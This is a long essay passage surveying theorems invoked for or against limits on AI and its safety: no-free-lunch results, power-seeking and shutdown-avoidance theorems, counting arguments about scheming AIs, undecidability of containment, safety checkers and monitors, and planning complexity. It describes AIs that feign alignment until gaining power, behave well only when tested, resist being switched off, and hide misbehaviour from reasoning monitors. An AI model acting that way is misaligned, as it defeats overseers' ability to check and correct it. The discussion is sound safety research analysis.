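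Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His main point is that the real world is highly structured, and he makes it with coins. If every sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then after a thousand heads in a row the chance of another head is still 50%. Laplace's rule of succession starts instead by assuming that the coin has some unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, it gives the next head a probability of

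$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2},$$

which after a thousand straight heads is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9%. If the coin turns out to be fair, the rule soon settles near 50% and loses little.

Yudkowsky then ranks predictors by how many kinds of sequence they can handle. A rule that always gives heads a 73% chance is right only for coins with that bias. Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also notice that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, while Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the flips are heads. "More general" is therefore meaningful for the sorts of sequence that the world tends to produce, even though all the predictors do equally well on a uniform average over all possible sequences. People are more general than octopuses in this sense. They can walk on the Moon, although they didn't evolve there, because the same physics applies there as on Earth.

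The theorem applies to brains as well as computers, so using it to put a ceiling on AI would also rule out things we already observe. If it prevented a machine from being far better than people at research or strategy, it would also prevent people from being far better than octopuses, and a chess program from beating someone who moves at random. Chollet could reply that he considers human intelligence specialised too, but an AI with the same specialities and much more skill would be enough to start an intelligence explosion, and the theorem gives no reason to think such an AI impossible. His essay also argued that minds depend on bodies and culture, a claim the theorem neither supports nor undermines.

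Chollet uses the theorem more modestly in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), to ask whether human intelligence is universal or merely broad. If it is merely broad, he suggests, researchers should measure AI against human tasks. That is a sensible conclusion about testing, but it sets no upper limit on AI capability.

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, cite the theorem against any definition of general intelligence that covers every computable task. They add that a system with finite energy would have almost none to spend on each of infinitely many tasks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, had already objected that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence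 complete BS*. Hassabis thinks brains are extremely general because they could learn almost anything given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Both sides can be right, because a tiny fraction of all conceivable problems could include every problem that anybody wants solved. As an alternative to general intelligence, Goldfeder and colleagues recommend an AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do. That should be no more comforting to someone who fears that AI will outdo people at designing weapons or winning elections.

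### Does every ability cost another?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has defended a looser principle, that improving a mind in one respect always makes it worse in another, so a mind that tries to do everything will lose to specialists. This principle doesn't depend on averaging over all problems. Hoel points to savants, people with one extraordinary ability and serious difficulties elsewhere. The writer Kevin Kelly similarly claims that every engineering design involves trade-offs, and wonders whether human intelligence might already be near the maximum.

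Trade-offs exist, but improving at one task requires getting worse at another only when there are no spare resources. A student who already studies every waking hour must drop some French to do more mathematics, but one who spends every evening watching television can improve at both. To derive a limit on AI from trade-offs, Hoel needs to show that people are already close to the best possible balance of abilities and that a machine would have to work with similar resources.

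*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post answering Hoel and Kelly, gives reasons to doubt both. Human brain size is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Neurons are already near the size at which random misfiring would become a problem, and signals between distant parts of the brain are slow. Evolution also selected people for reproducing in small social groups, which rewards being likeable as well as being right. None of these limits applies to a data centre. The post adds that mental abilities mostly go together in people, whereas we would expect the opposite if each came at the expense of the others, and that some savants show no notable weakness.

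A machine can also avoid some trade-offs by switching between methods. If careful checking gets in the way of inventing freely, a program can do one and then the other, and it can hand a chess position to a chess program. A specialist may still do better in its own field, but that matters less if the generalist can use the specialist as a tool.

### What survives of the theorems

The theorems do establish something important about learning, which is that data alone never determine what to expect next. Ebtekar and colleagues have a nice example. A hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range, and we learn that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Most people would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But the rule

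$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11),$$

keeping only the remainder after division by 19, fits all three observations and turns 0 into 9. Preferring the simpler rule is an inductive bias, an assumption that leads a learner to favour some patterns over others that fit equally well.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the same count applies to learning a bias from experience, because past problems are just data about what the next problem will be. They imagine creatures that are each born with a rule drawn at random from all possible rules for these 19 numbers. Every day brings one number, and creatures that give the wrong answer die. After three days, all the survivors have the first three answers right, yet only one in 19 of them will survive the fourth day. Selection cannot make such a population any better at getting the next answer right. They suggest that real evolution had a bias from the start, because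 it began with molecules that could form simple computing machines more easily than complicated ones.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept a version of the theorem that doesn't involve an average. For any fixed rule that goes from data to conclusions, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other rule does well. They add that many standard methods are not fixed rules of this kind, because the user also has to supply a model, which is a set of candidate patterns. We can often prove that such a method will do nearly as well as the best pattern in the model, but the user has to choose a model that suits the problem.

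Saying that the real world is structured only partly answers the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready granted in 1997 that no practitioner faces a uniform spread of problems, but pointed out that structure alone does not justify any particular method, because the method has to match the actual structure. Someone therefore has to say what the structure is and check that real learners can use it.

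Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) did this for machine learning in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Almost all random data are incompressible. At most one random string in 1,024 has a program 11 bits shorter than itself, and fewer than one in $10^{300}$ has a program 1,000 bits shorter. Real data are different, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets far below the length that random labels would need.

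Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether networks are biased towards simple patterns in general, or only towards the patterns engineers designed them to find. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as pictures, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still learned, even though the pictures had no meaningful layout. From the networks' compressed size, the researchers could prove that most of their accuracy would carry over to new data. The language model GPT-3 was biased towards simple number sequences, more strongly in its larger versions, and even untrained language models had some of this bias. In practice, a single type of network has also replaced many specialised programs for language, images and other data, which is hard to reconcile with Hoel's principle.

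There are limits to what simplicity can explain. How long a program is depends on the programming language, so there is no neutral measure of simplicity. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some search methods do better than others if simpler problems are more likely, but the guaranteed advantage need not be big. Still, the evidence is enough to break the link between the theorems and any practical ceiling on AI. (Michael Guerzhoy makes a related objection, about arbitrary distributions, to a claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data.)

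### Inferring what people want

The theorems' real lesson is that data leave the answer open, which is also a problem for people trying to make AI safe. One proposal is for a machine to work out what people value by watching what they do. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour and a preference for simplicity are not enough to determine those values.

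Suppose a man on a diet eats a slice of cake. He might want the cake and act sensibly, or want to lose weight but have a weak will. He might also hate cake and always do the opposite of what he wants, or want nothing and eat by reflex. We can extend each explanation to cover everything he ever does. Armstrong and Mindermann describe each explanation as a pair of a reward function $R$ (what he wants) and a planner $p$ (how he turns wants into actions). A pair fits his behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$, and many very different pairs fit.

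Simplicity doesn't help here, though it did in the similar case of the three-point table. Running a correct pair's planner on its reward function produces the behaviour, so no correct pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. But a few extra lines turn that program into a silly pair, such as a perfect planner with a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does, or a perfectly perverse planner with the opposite reward. Both are longer than the simplest pair by at most a fixed amount, while the true account has to spell out the man's values and his weaknesses separately and may well be longer.

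Armstrong and Mindermann's result is harder to rebut than the usual no-free-lunch argument, because it needs no uniform distribution and the standard reply about simplicity does not defeat it. We can still add assumptions, as people do when they take regret as a sign that someone made a mistake. They say that such assumptions are necessary and that observation alone cannot supply them. The theorem also does not prevent a machine from predicting behaviour, including what people will say about right and wrong. The difficulty arises when we want the machine to correct our mistakes, because it then has to distinguish them from our preferences.

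### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) averages over goals. In a simple example, a machine can go left, to a single outcome, or right, where it can choose between two. Its goal gives each outcome a reward, and it always picks the outcome with the highest reward. If each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the best, the machine goes right two times in three. With 99 outcomes on the right, it goes right 99 times in 100. If going left means letting someone switch the machine off, the machine does better by staying on for most goals.

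The general theorem doesn't require every possible reward function to be equally likely. It covers any assignment of rewards, shuffled among the outcomes in every possible way. Under certain conditions on how the options are arranged, going right is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled versions as going left is. Igel and Toussaint's condition uses the same shuffling. In their setting, all searchers perform equally well on average because a searcher has no information about where the good scores are. Turner's machine has exact information about its rewards, so all that matters is which side has more outcomes where the highest reward could be.

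However, nobody chooses a machine's goals by shuffling. An engineer who wants the machine to go left will try to give the left outcome the highest reward. The two-thirds figure becomes relevant if the engineer fails and the resulting goal has nothing to do with left or right. How often that happens depends on how training works, which the theorem does not cover.

The 2021 paper cautions that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the result does not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the mathematics to decision-makers that are not optimal, provided changing some parameter can redirect them from one outcome to another. Turner has since criticised the earlier paper's focus on optimal behaviour. He argues that a reward during training strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, and need not become a goal of the trained system.

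An older argument for the same conclusion needs no distribution. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it while switched off, and similar reasoning applies to many other long-term goals, taken one at a time. This supports the conditional claim that an AI competently pursuing such a goal will have a reason to avoid being switched off. It does not establish how likely people are to build such an AI.

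### Counting schemers

Some people go further and count possible minds. SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, quotes Yudkowsky as writing that every claim about all minds describable in a trillion bits or less has two to the trillionth power chances to be false. Gyges compares this with the creationist argument that proteins could not have evolved because nearly all chains of amino acids are useless. Evolution modifies working proteins, which tend to resemble one another, rather than picking chains at random. AI developers likewise start from existing systems and data that people produced.

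Gyges is right that the size of the space of possible minds supports only a claim about "some possible mind", and that predicting what people will actually build requires more than that. But this doesn't show that the minds people build will be safe. Human data contain plenty of deceit and ambition, and Gyges concedes that an AI could easily be at least as different from us as we are from crabs.

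A more careful counting argument takes training into account. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AIs that pretend to share their trainers' aims to gain power later. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, whereas almost any ambitious long-term goal could give an AI a reason to behave well until it has power. If many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, perhaps training will usually produce a schemer. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for sufficiently capable AIs trained with the standard methods of the time.

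Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything. There are $10^{1000}$ ways to label 1,000 new pictures of handwritten digits, and for each way, some function produces those labels and also fits all the training data perfectly. Nearly all of these functions get only about 100 of the new pictures right, while trained networks get more than 990 right. So an argument that gives every function equal weight would wrongly predict that trained networks do no better than guessing on new pictures.

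Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, answered that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training searches through settings of a network's adjustable numbers, and far more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones. A count of settings, or of programs weighted by simplicity, correctly predicts that networks will learn to read digits. This is a fair reply, but the argument for scheming must now show that schemers are common by the new measure, not just that many goals could lead to scheming, and nobody has counted schemers that way.

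Carlsmith himself had separated a strict version of the argument, which assigns equal chances to the possible goals, from a "hazy" version that he took more seriously. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways training could produce a schemer, and we know too little about training to dismiss them. That can justify taking the possibility seriously, but it can't determine a probability. His 25% estimate is a judgement that also draws on other considerations.

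The example of the digits is also weak because memorising is easier to detect than scheming. A network that memorises its training pictures fails when tested on new ones. A schemer would pass the same tests as an honest AI, because it behaves well whenever it thinks someone is checking. The success of neural networks on new data is good evidence that training favours patterns that carry over to similar cases. Honesty and scheming could both be such patterns, so researchers have to study trained systems to find out which one training favours.

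## Proofs that no test can certify every AI as safe

Nobody can write a program that reads any AI's code and always reports correctly whether that AI will ever do harm. Such a program would make it easy to tell honest AIs from schemers. The impossibility proof takes only a few lines and uses a result that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some people conclude from the proof that nobody could ever contain a superintelligence.

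### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs eventually stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 10 stops. Another might check 4, 6, 8 and so on, stopping only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, so knowing whether this program stops would settle his conjecture. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops.

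Suppose a program H could always tell whether a program stops on a given input. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P stops when given its own text. If H answers "stops", D goes into an endless loop, and if H answers "runs forever", D stops. Suppose D is then given its own text. D does the opposite of whatever H answers about it, so H is wrong, and no program can always give the right answer. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will ever have a sequel. The catalogue fails when an author looks up his own book and does the opposite.

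In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that is semantic (it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs) and non-trivial (some programs have it and others don't). One such property is sometimes outputting the word "fire". To find out whether a program T stops on an input I, one could build a new program that first runs T on I and then prints "fire". The new program has the property exactly when T stops, so a perfect test for the property would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover a program's length, which is not a semantic property and which anyone can measure.

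### The proof about harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to safety. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that reports whether a program R will harm people when its input is D, a description of the state of the world. A control system would use it to block every harmful run and allow all the others. They then define a program called HaltHarm, which takes any T and I and does two things:

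1. It runs T on I.
2. It does something that harms people.

Running T only rearranges symbols, so step 1 harms nobody. HaltHarm reaches step 2 only if T stops. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T stops on I. A Harm function that was always right would solve the halting problem, so no such function exists.

The argument so far concerns arbitrary programs, most of which are nothing like an AI. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume (Assumption 2) that a superintelligent machine's program can simulate a universal Turing machine, can take any input that a universal machine could, and has at least one operation that harms people in a finite time. A single program of this kind is enough to cause the problem, because its input can describe any T and I.

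They also concede that people already handle many undecidable problems with approximate methods, so the best case for containment is "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". They point out that billions of programs run on connected machines today, and nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a nuclear war. They doubt that we can count on the same practical safety with a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot answer that question.

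To show how hard the problem is in practice, Alfonseca and colleagues compared it with the search for "busy beavers", the Turing machines that, for a given number of states, write the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping. No general method can identify them, and the paper noted that about 40 five-state machines remained unsolved. Alfonseca and colleagues thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligence, with vastly more states, would be harder still. But in 2024 an online collaboration settled all the roughly 17 trillion five-state machines with a computer-checked proof. Size is also a poor guide to difficulty, since a payroll program with a million lines can be easier to predict than some machines with six states.

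### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Like other undecidability results, the theorem rules out only a fully general method, but engineers want to know about particular programs. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

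This doesn't fully deal with Assumption 2, under which a particular program can run arbitrary ones. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that a capable AI would choose ones likely to finish and be useful anyway. A person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, but that doesn't make people unpredictable in principle. The same point counts against *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which argues from the halting problem and a related theorem of Kurt Gödel's that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable. The theorems imply that some questions about such a system have no general method of solution, but not that these include the questions people care about.

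Many AI agents now write and run their own code, so their designers have not taken the option CSER describes. The designers can still limit how long that code runs. If the limit is an hour, a checker can find out what the code will output by running a copy in isolation for an hour. Predicting how that output will affect people is much harder because it requires an accurate model of the world. That difficulty has nothing to do with halting, and CSER accepts that complex programs can have consequences nobody foresees.

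Alfonseca and colleagues also used Rice's theorem to argue that we might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, replied that the theorem may not apply. It covers only semantic properties, which depend on a program's answers and not on how fast it gives them. Fox thinks intelligence also depends on speed, since few people would have been impressed by a ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question. This objection removes one argument for undecidability but doesn't provide a test, and Fox shows that some properties the theorem doesn't cover are still undecidable. The objection also doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

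### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

The control system that Alfonseca and colleagues define has to allow every harmless program, but real safeguards don't have to. An airline can't know what is inside every possible sealed box, so it can refuse any box that its scanners can't see into, even though some of those boxes are harmless. Likewise, a checker can reject every program that it can't prove safe. It would reject HaltHarm for containing a harmful step, whether or not the program ever reaches that step. The halting problem doesn't prevent anyone from building such a checker.

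Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, puts this in terms of three goals. A checker is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, complete if it never rejects a safe one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Agarwal argues that no checker can achieve all three but that any two are possible. For example, a checker that approves everything is complete and tractable, while one that rejects everything is sound and tractable. The practical value of a sound and tractable checker therefore depends on how many useful systems it rejects.

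Agarwal measured this for a tiny network with two inputs and 32 internal units. She trained it to give an output of at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method calculated how low the output could go over a whole range of inputs. It certified regions covering up to 49% of the target area, but was inconclusive at 64% or more. Slower, exact methods exist for networks of moderate size, such as those that control a device.

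*Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that a program learning to check chains of reasoning can make many more mistakes if it must never approve bad reasoning. Suppose it starts with 1,024 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and finds out after each verdict whether it was right. If it follows the majority of the remaining rules, every mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most ten mistakes. If it must never approve bad reasoning, it can approve only when all the remaining rules do. Each mistake may then eliminate only one rule, so it can reject good reasoning 1,023 times before it learns which rule is correct. Whether the extra rejections are justified depends on how bad a wrong approval would be.

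Agarwal also argues that no finite number of tests can certify a system for infinitely many inputs. Her example is a filter that outputs 1 for any input above some setting and counts as safe if the setting is at most 0.05. A safe filter set to 0.04 and an unsafe one set to 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who never tries such an input can't tell them apart. But anyone who can read the setting needs no tests. The argument therefore applies to outsiders who can only try inputs, not to developers who can inspect the system. In her own experiment, Agarwal certified infinitely many inputs with one calculation.

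A large network is also difficult to inspect because it has too many possible states to check one by one. Many networks consist of units that either pass a signal on or output zero. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a linear function of the input, which is easy to check. But 300 units have $2^{300}$ possible combinations of active and inactive units. Deciding whether any input leads to a forbidden output is NP-complete. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), searching for a hidden trigger that works on every input is harder in theory, because it combines "for some trigger" with "for every input". Agarwal notes that these hardness results are the ones that apply to deployed language models, which have a fixed limit on input length and are not strictly universal machines.

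### Building from safe parts

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every AI, and recommend designing AIs so that nobody needs one. Engineers would start with a few components that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, each layer of a standard network takes a fixed number of steps, so any finite stack of layers always finishes. A final step that forces every output to be from 0 to 1 guarantees a valid probability, whatever the rest of the network computes.

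Melo and colleagues also suggest adding a judge, a program that examines each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. As long as the AI always finishes running, the combined system never produces an output that the judge rejects. They say the main difficulty is defining the judge. Another problem is that an agent acts many times in a row, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss the combined effect of those actions.

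Some properties are much more likely than others to be preserved when parts are combined. Two programs that always finish will still finish if one runs after the other, but two medicines that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that alignment is more like the safety of medicines, because AIs that each behave well can behave badly as a group. Building from safe parts is therefore most promising for narrow guarantees, such as limits on running time or on which files a program can open.

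Melo and colleagues suggest giving an AI a goal that includes a growing penalty for continuing to run, and claim that this guarantees it will stop. The guarantee holds only if the AI pursues the goal its designers gave it, which is usually in doubt. They also propose a counter that cuts the program off after a fixed number of steps, and this doesn't depend on the AI's goals.

### Finite machines

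Turing's proof assumes unlimited memory, but real computers have a fixed amount. A computer with $M$ bits of memory has at most $2^M$ states. If it receives no new input and is still running after $2^M$ steps, it must have been in the same state twice, so it will loop forever. The halting problem for such a machine is therefore decidable.

With only 1,000 bits, the check could take $10^{301}$ steps. Checking an AI's response to every possible input is also infeasible, since there are $2^L$ inputs of $L$ bits. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that designers aim for systems whose checks take about $2^{80}$ steps. A processor doing a billion steps a second would take 38 million years, but a large AI data centre doing $10^{20}$ steps a second would take under four hours.

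A general test for harmlessness needs a limit on the length of the input as well as on the running time. Consider a program that takes a number $n$, runs another program T for $n$ steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then and nothing otherwise. It always finishes, but it is harmless for every $n$ exactly when T never stops. Since no general method can decide whether T stops, none can decide whether a program is harmless on inputs of every length, even if the program is certain to finish.

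Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that safety is undecidable in general even if all hardware is finite. He uses Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. It follows that no method can decide, for every safety rule, whether the rule holds on all possible finite hardware. But that hardware includes computers bigger than the Earth. Someone installing an AI in a data centre needs a guarantee only for machines up to a certain size, and with that limit the question is decidable. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that it is decidable for any one fixed structure.

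He adds that the check can still be PSPACE-hard, and compares it to chess, which is finite but has about $10^{44}$ positions. This is a better objection, but it applies to the worst case among all the safety rules that a very expressive logical language can state. He acknowledges that it doesn't make every rule hard to check.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

An AI that passes a safety check might later modify itself. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for a broad class of self-modification methods, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a change will affect a program's safety. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe (or unsafe) through a change. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do, and that such systems are no longer general.

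That conclusion does not follow from the theorem, which rules out a method that works for all self-modifying programs but not a proof about a particular one. For example, a program could rewrite itself forever so that its first version prints 1, its second prints 2, and so on. A one-line proof would still show that every version only prints a number.

Operators could require a more useful system to prove, with each change it proposes, that the new version is safe and will follow the same rule about later changes. If the first version is safe and every change comes with a valid proof, every later version is safe too. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such proofs and objects that the system would have to give up safe actions whose proofs are too long. This would make the system less useful, possibly much less, but it would not make it less safe.

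He also argues that having a second AI supervise the first doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself need auditing. This objection applies when the supervisor has to work out for itself whether the AI is safe. Checking a finished proof takes much less intelligence than finding one, and a short program that people can inspect line by line can do it. The harder part is defining "safe" and describing the world accurately enough for the proof to be about the right thing. Großmann makes this point about proposals for guaranteed safe AI, whose guarantees are only as good as their models of the world.

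### When worst cases turn up

Großmann concedes that these are "general worst-case results" and that they don't make every system hard to check. He argues that the worst case is still the right standard for a general guarantee, because a guarantee has to cover rare and difficult cases. He is right, but most of what people rely on has no such guarantee. How much the worst case matters in practice depends on how likely it is to occur.

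CSER observes that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. The proofs illustrate this, since each relies on a deliberately constructed case. D calls the program meant to predict it. Yao hides a trap behind a pseudorandom function, a cryptographic tool whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. Gumbau Mezquita defines a system that behaves well only on the inputs a checker will examine. Programs like these rarely arise by accident, so the worst case matters most when something selects for it.

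Attackers deliberately search for the inputs on which a system fails. Suppose a filter misses one harmful message in a billion. It would almost never fail if harmful messages arrived at random, but an attacker can look for a message that it misses and then reuse it. A failure rate measured on ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will withstand attackers. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) makes a similar point about test scores. If a system passes 99.9% of its tests, the 0.1% it fails are more informative than the score, because a claim of safety has to rule out failures.

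An optimiser can have the same effect without any malice. Suppose engineers generate designs until one passes a safety check that approves every safe design and, by mistake, one in 1,000 unsafe ones. If half the designs are safe, only about one approved design in 1,000 will be unsafe. If one design in 10,000 is safe, about 91% of approved designs will be unsafe, even though the check is equally accurate. Training can also favour systems that pass by mistake, because it keeps adjusting a system towards whatever scores well. Großmann cites experiments in which training AIs against a monitor that read their reasoning encouraged them to conceal misbehaviour.

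Testers can limit this kind of selection by choosing their tests at random after the system is final. If a system fails on at least 1% of inputs, the chance that it passes 500 random tests is at most $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. This method works however complicated the system is, and theorems about halting don't rule it out. But 500 tests would probably miss a failure that occurs on one input in a million, and random testing doesn't protect against a system that can tell when someone is testing it.

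Großmann also argues that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in a million uses will fail 1,000 times a day if people use it a billion times a day. This is a good reason to want very low failure rates, but it is about the average case and doesn't depend on the halting problem being unsolvable.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends a focus on the worst case by comparing AI safety to cryptography. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he concentrates on superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that anyone who can control the hardest kind of AI can also control the easier kinds. But a proof that nobody can control the hardest kind would not show that the easier kinds are uncontrollable, and Yampolskiy grants that people can fully verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He argues that this isn't enough, because progress will eventually force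 people to face the hardest kind and because partial safety is worthless when extinction is possible. Neither claim is a theorem, and reducing the chance of extinction from 10% to 1% would be worth a great deal.

### Gödel's theorem and machine minds

The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that no machine can match the human mind. They started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, which is closely related to the halting problem. The theorem covers any formal system F, meaning a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply, that includes basic arithmetic and is consistent. A consistent system never proves both a statement and its opposite. Gödel showed how to write a statement of arithmetic, G, that amounts to "G has no proof in F". If F proved G, it could also verify that this proof exists, and so prove the opposite of G. A consistent F therefore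 can't prove G, which means that G is true.

Lucas and Penrose point out that we have just seen G is true, although F cannot prove it. They argue that for any machine proposed as a model of the human mind, a person can see a truth the machine cannot prove, so the mind is not a machine. This is why Penrose believes that brains do something no computer can.

The usual reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave in 1960, is that we have only seen that G is true *if F is consistent*, which F can prove too. To do better than F, a person would have to know that F is consistent, which would be hard to know about a system complicated enough to imitate a human mathematician. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that it contained a contradiction.

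Another mistake in the argument is confusing "for every machine there is a truth it cannot prove" with "there is a truth that no machine can prove". If we add G to F as an axiom, we get another machine that proves G immediately. That machine has its own Gödel statement, but people may have similar limits. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else can see that it is true. Turing had also already replied in 1947 that the theorem limits only machines that never make mistakes. A machine that guesses, errs and corrects itself, as mathematicians do, is not a consistent formal system.

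AI systems proved several major results in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026. This is strong evidence against the popular version of Penrose's view, that machines can follow rules but cannot come up with the ideas that new mathematics needs. It does not refute the strict version, because Gödel's theorem allows a machine to prove any number of important results as long as it cannot prove some statement about itself. When an AI's proof passes a computer proof checker, the result is by definition a theorem of some formal system, so it is not one of the truths that Lucas and Penrose said that system could not prove. The reasons to reject the strict version are still the ones that Putnam and Turing gave.

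## Complexity limits on planning and prediction

No program can solve the halting problem in general, however long it runs. Most planning problems can in principle be solved by trying every possible plan, but there can be far too many to try. Some people argue that this will stop AI from becoming much more powerful than humans, because a more intelligent planner runs into the same explosion of possibilities. The theorems they cite are about guaranteeing an answer to every problem in a large family, and people already manage without such guarantees. Limits on predicting chaotic systems are harder to get around.

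### How hard planning is

In classical planning, the planner knows everything relevant about the world, and the result of every action is certain. A situation is a list of conditions that are each true or false, such as "the parcel is in the van". Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some conditions true or false. The planner must find a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that deciding whether such a series exists is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

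With $n$ true-or-false conditions there are $2^n$ possible situations, and even the shortest plan can be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, for example, moving a stack of 64 discs from one peg to another takes at least $2^{64}-1$ moves, or about 585 billion years at one move a second.

A planner needs little memory to decide whether a plan exists. To check whether it can get from A to B in 1,024 steps, it picks a possible midpoint M and checks whether it can get from A to M in 512 steps and from M to B in another 512. It splits each half in the same way, and after ten splits only single steps remain. It has to remember only about ten midpoints at a time, but it may have to try an astronomical number of combinations. Bylander showed that no much easier method works in general by translating Turing machines with limited tape into planning problems, with one action for each rule at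 each tape square. A fast general planner could therefore quickly answer every question in PSPACE.

Planners usually have incomplete information, as when a doctor infers a patient's condition from symptoms and test results. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) studies planning over a fixed number of steps when actions have uncertain results. Finding the best policy takes polynomial time if the planner can always see the current state, but the problem is PSPACE-complete if the state is partly hidden, because the best action may then depend on everything the planner has seen so far. With ten possible observations at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of observations after 20 steps. With no observations, the problem is only NP-complete, because a plan is then a list of actions.

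Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that, even with unlimited time to prepare, probably no one could write a fast program of modest size that always acts optimally. Training an AI is a kind of advance preparation, so this limits what training can achieve. But the limit is only on acting optimally, and it applies to people as well.

The problem gets harder still when several agents have to cooperate and each sees different clues. It is then provably intractable, without any assumption about P and NP. With a single agent but no limit on the number of steps, planning with hidden information is undecidable. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that no program can always tell whether some plan has more than a given chance of success, a result they first published in 1999. Finding an approximately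 best plan is also undecidable if distant rewards count as much as near ones. But if each step's reward counts for only 99% as much as the one before, a planner that needs only an approximate answer can ignore everything after the first 1,000 steps, which is worth less than one part in 20,000 of the greatest possible total.

### Easier cases

Bylander observed that no intelligent creature has time for intractable computations. People therefore aren't solving the general planning problem when they plan. Bylander set aside methods that work on most problems but not all, and looked for families in which every problem is easy. One such family includes a slightly modified version of the blocks world, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the required stacks from the bottom up, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard.

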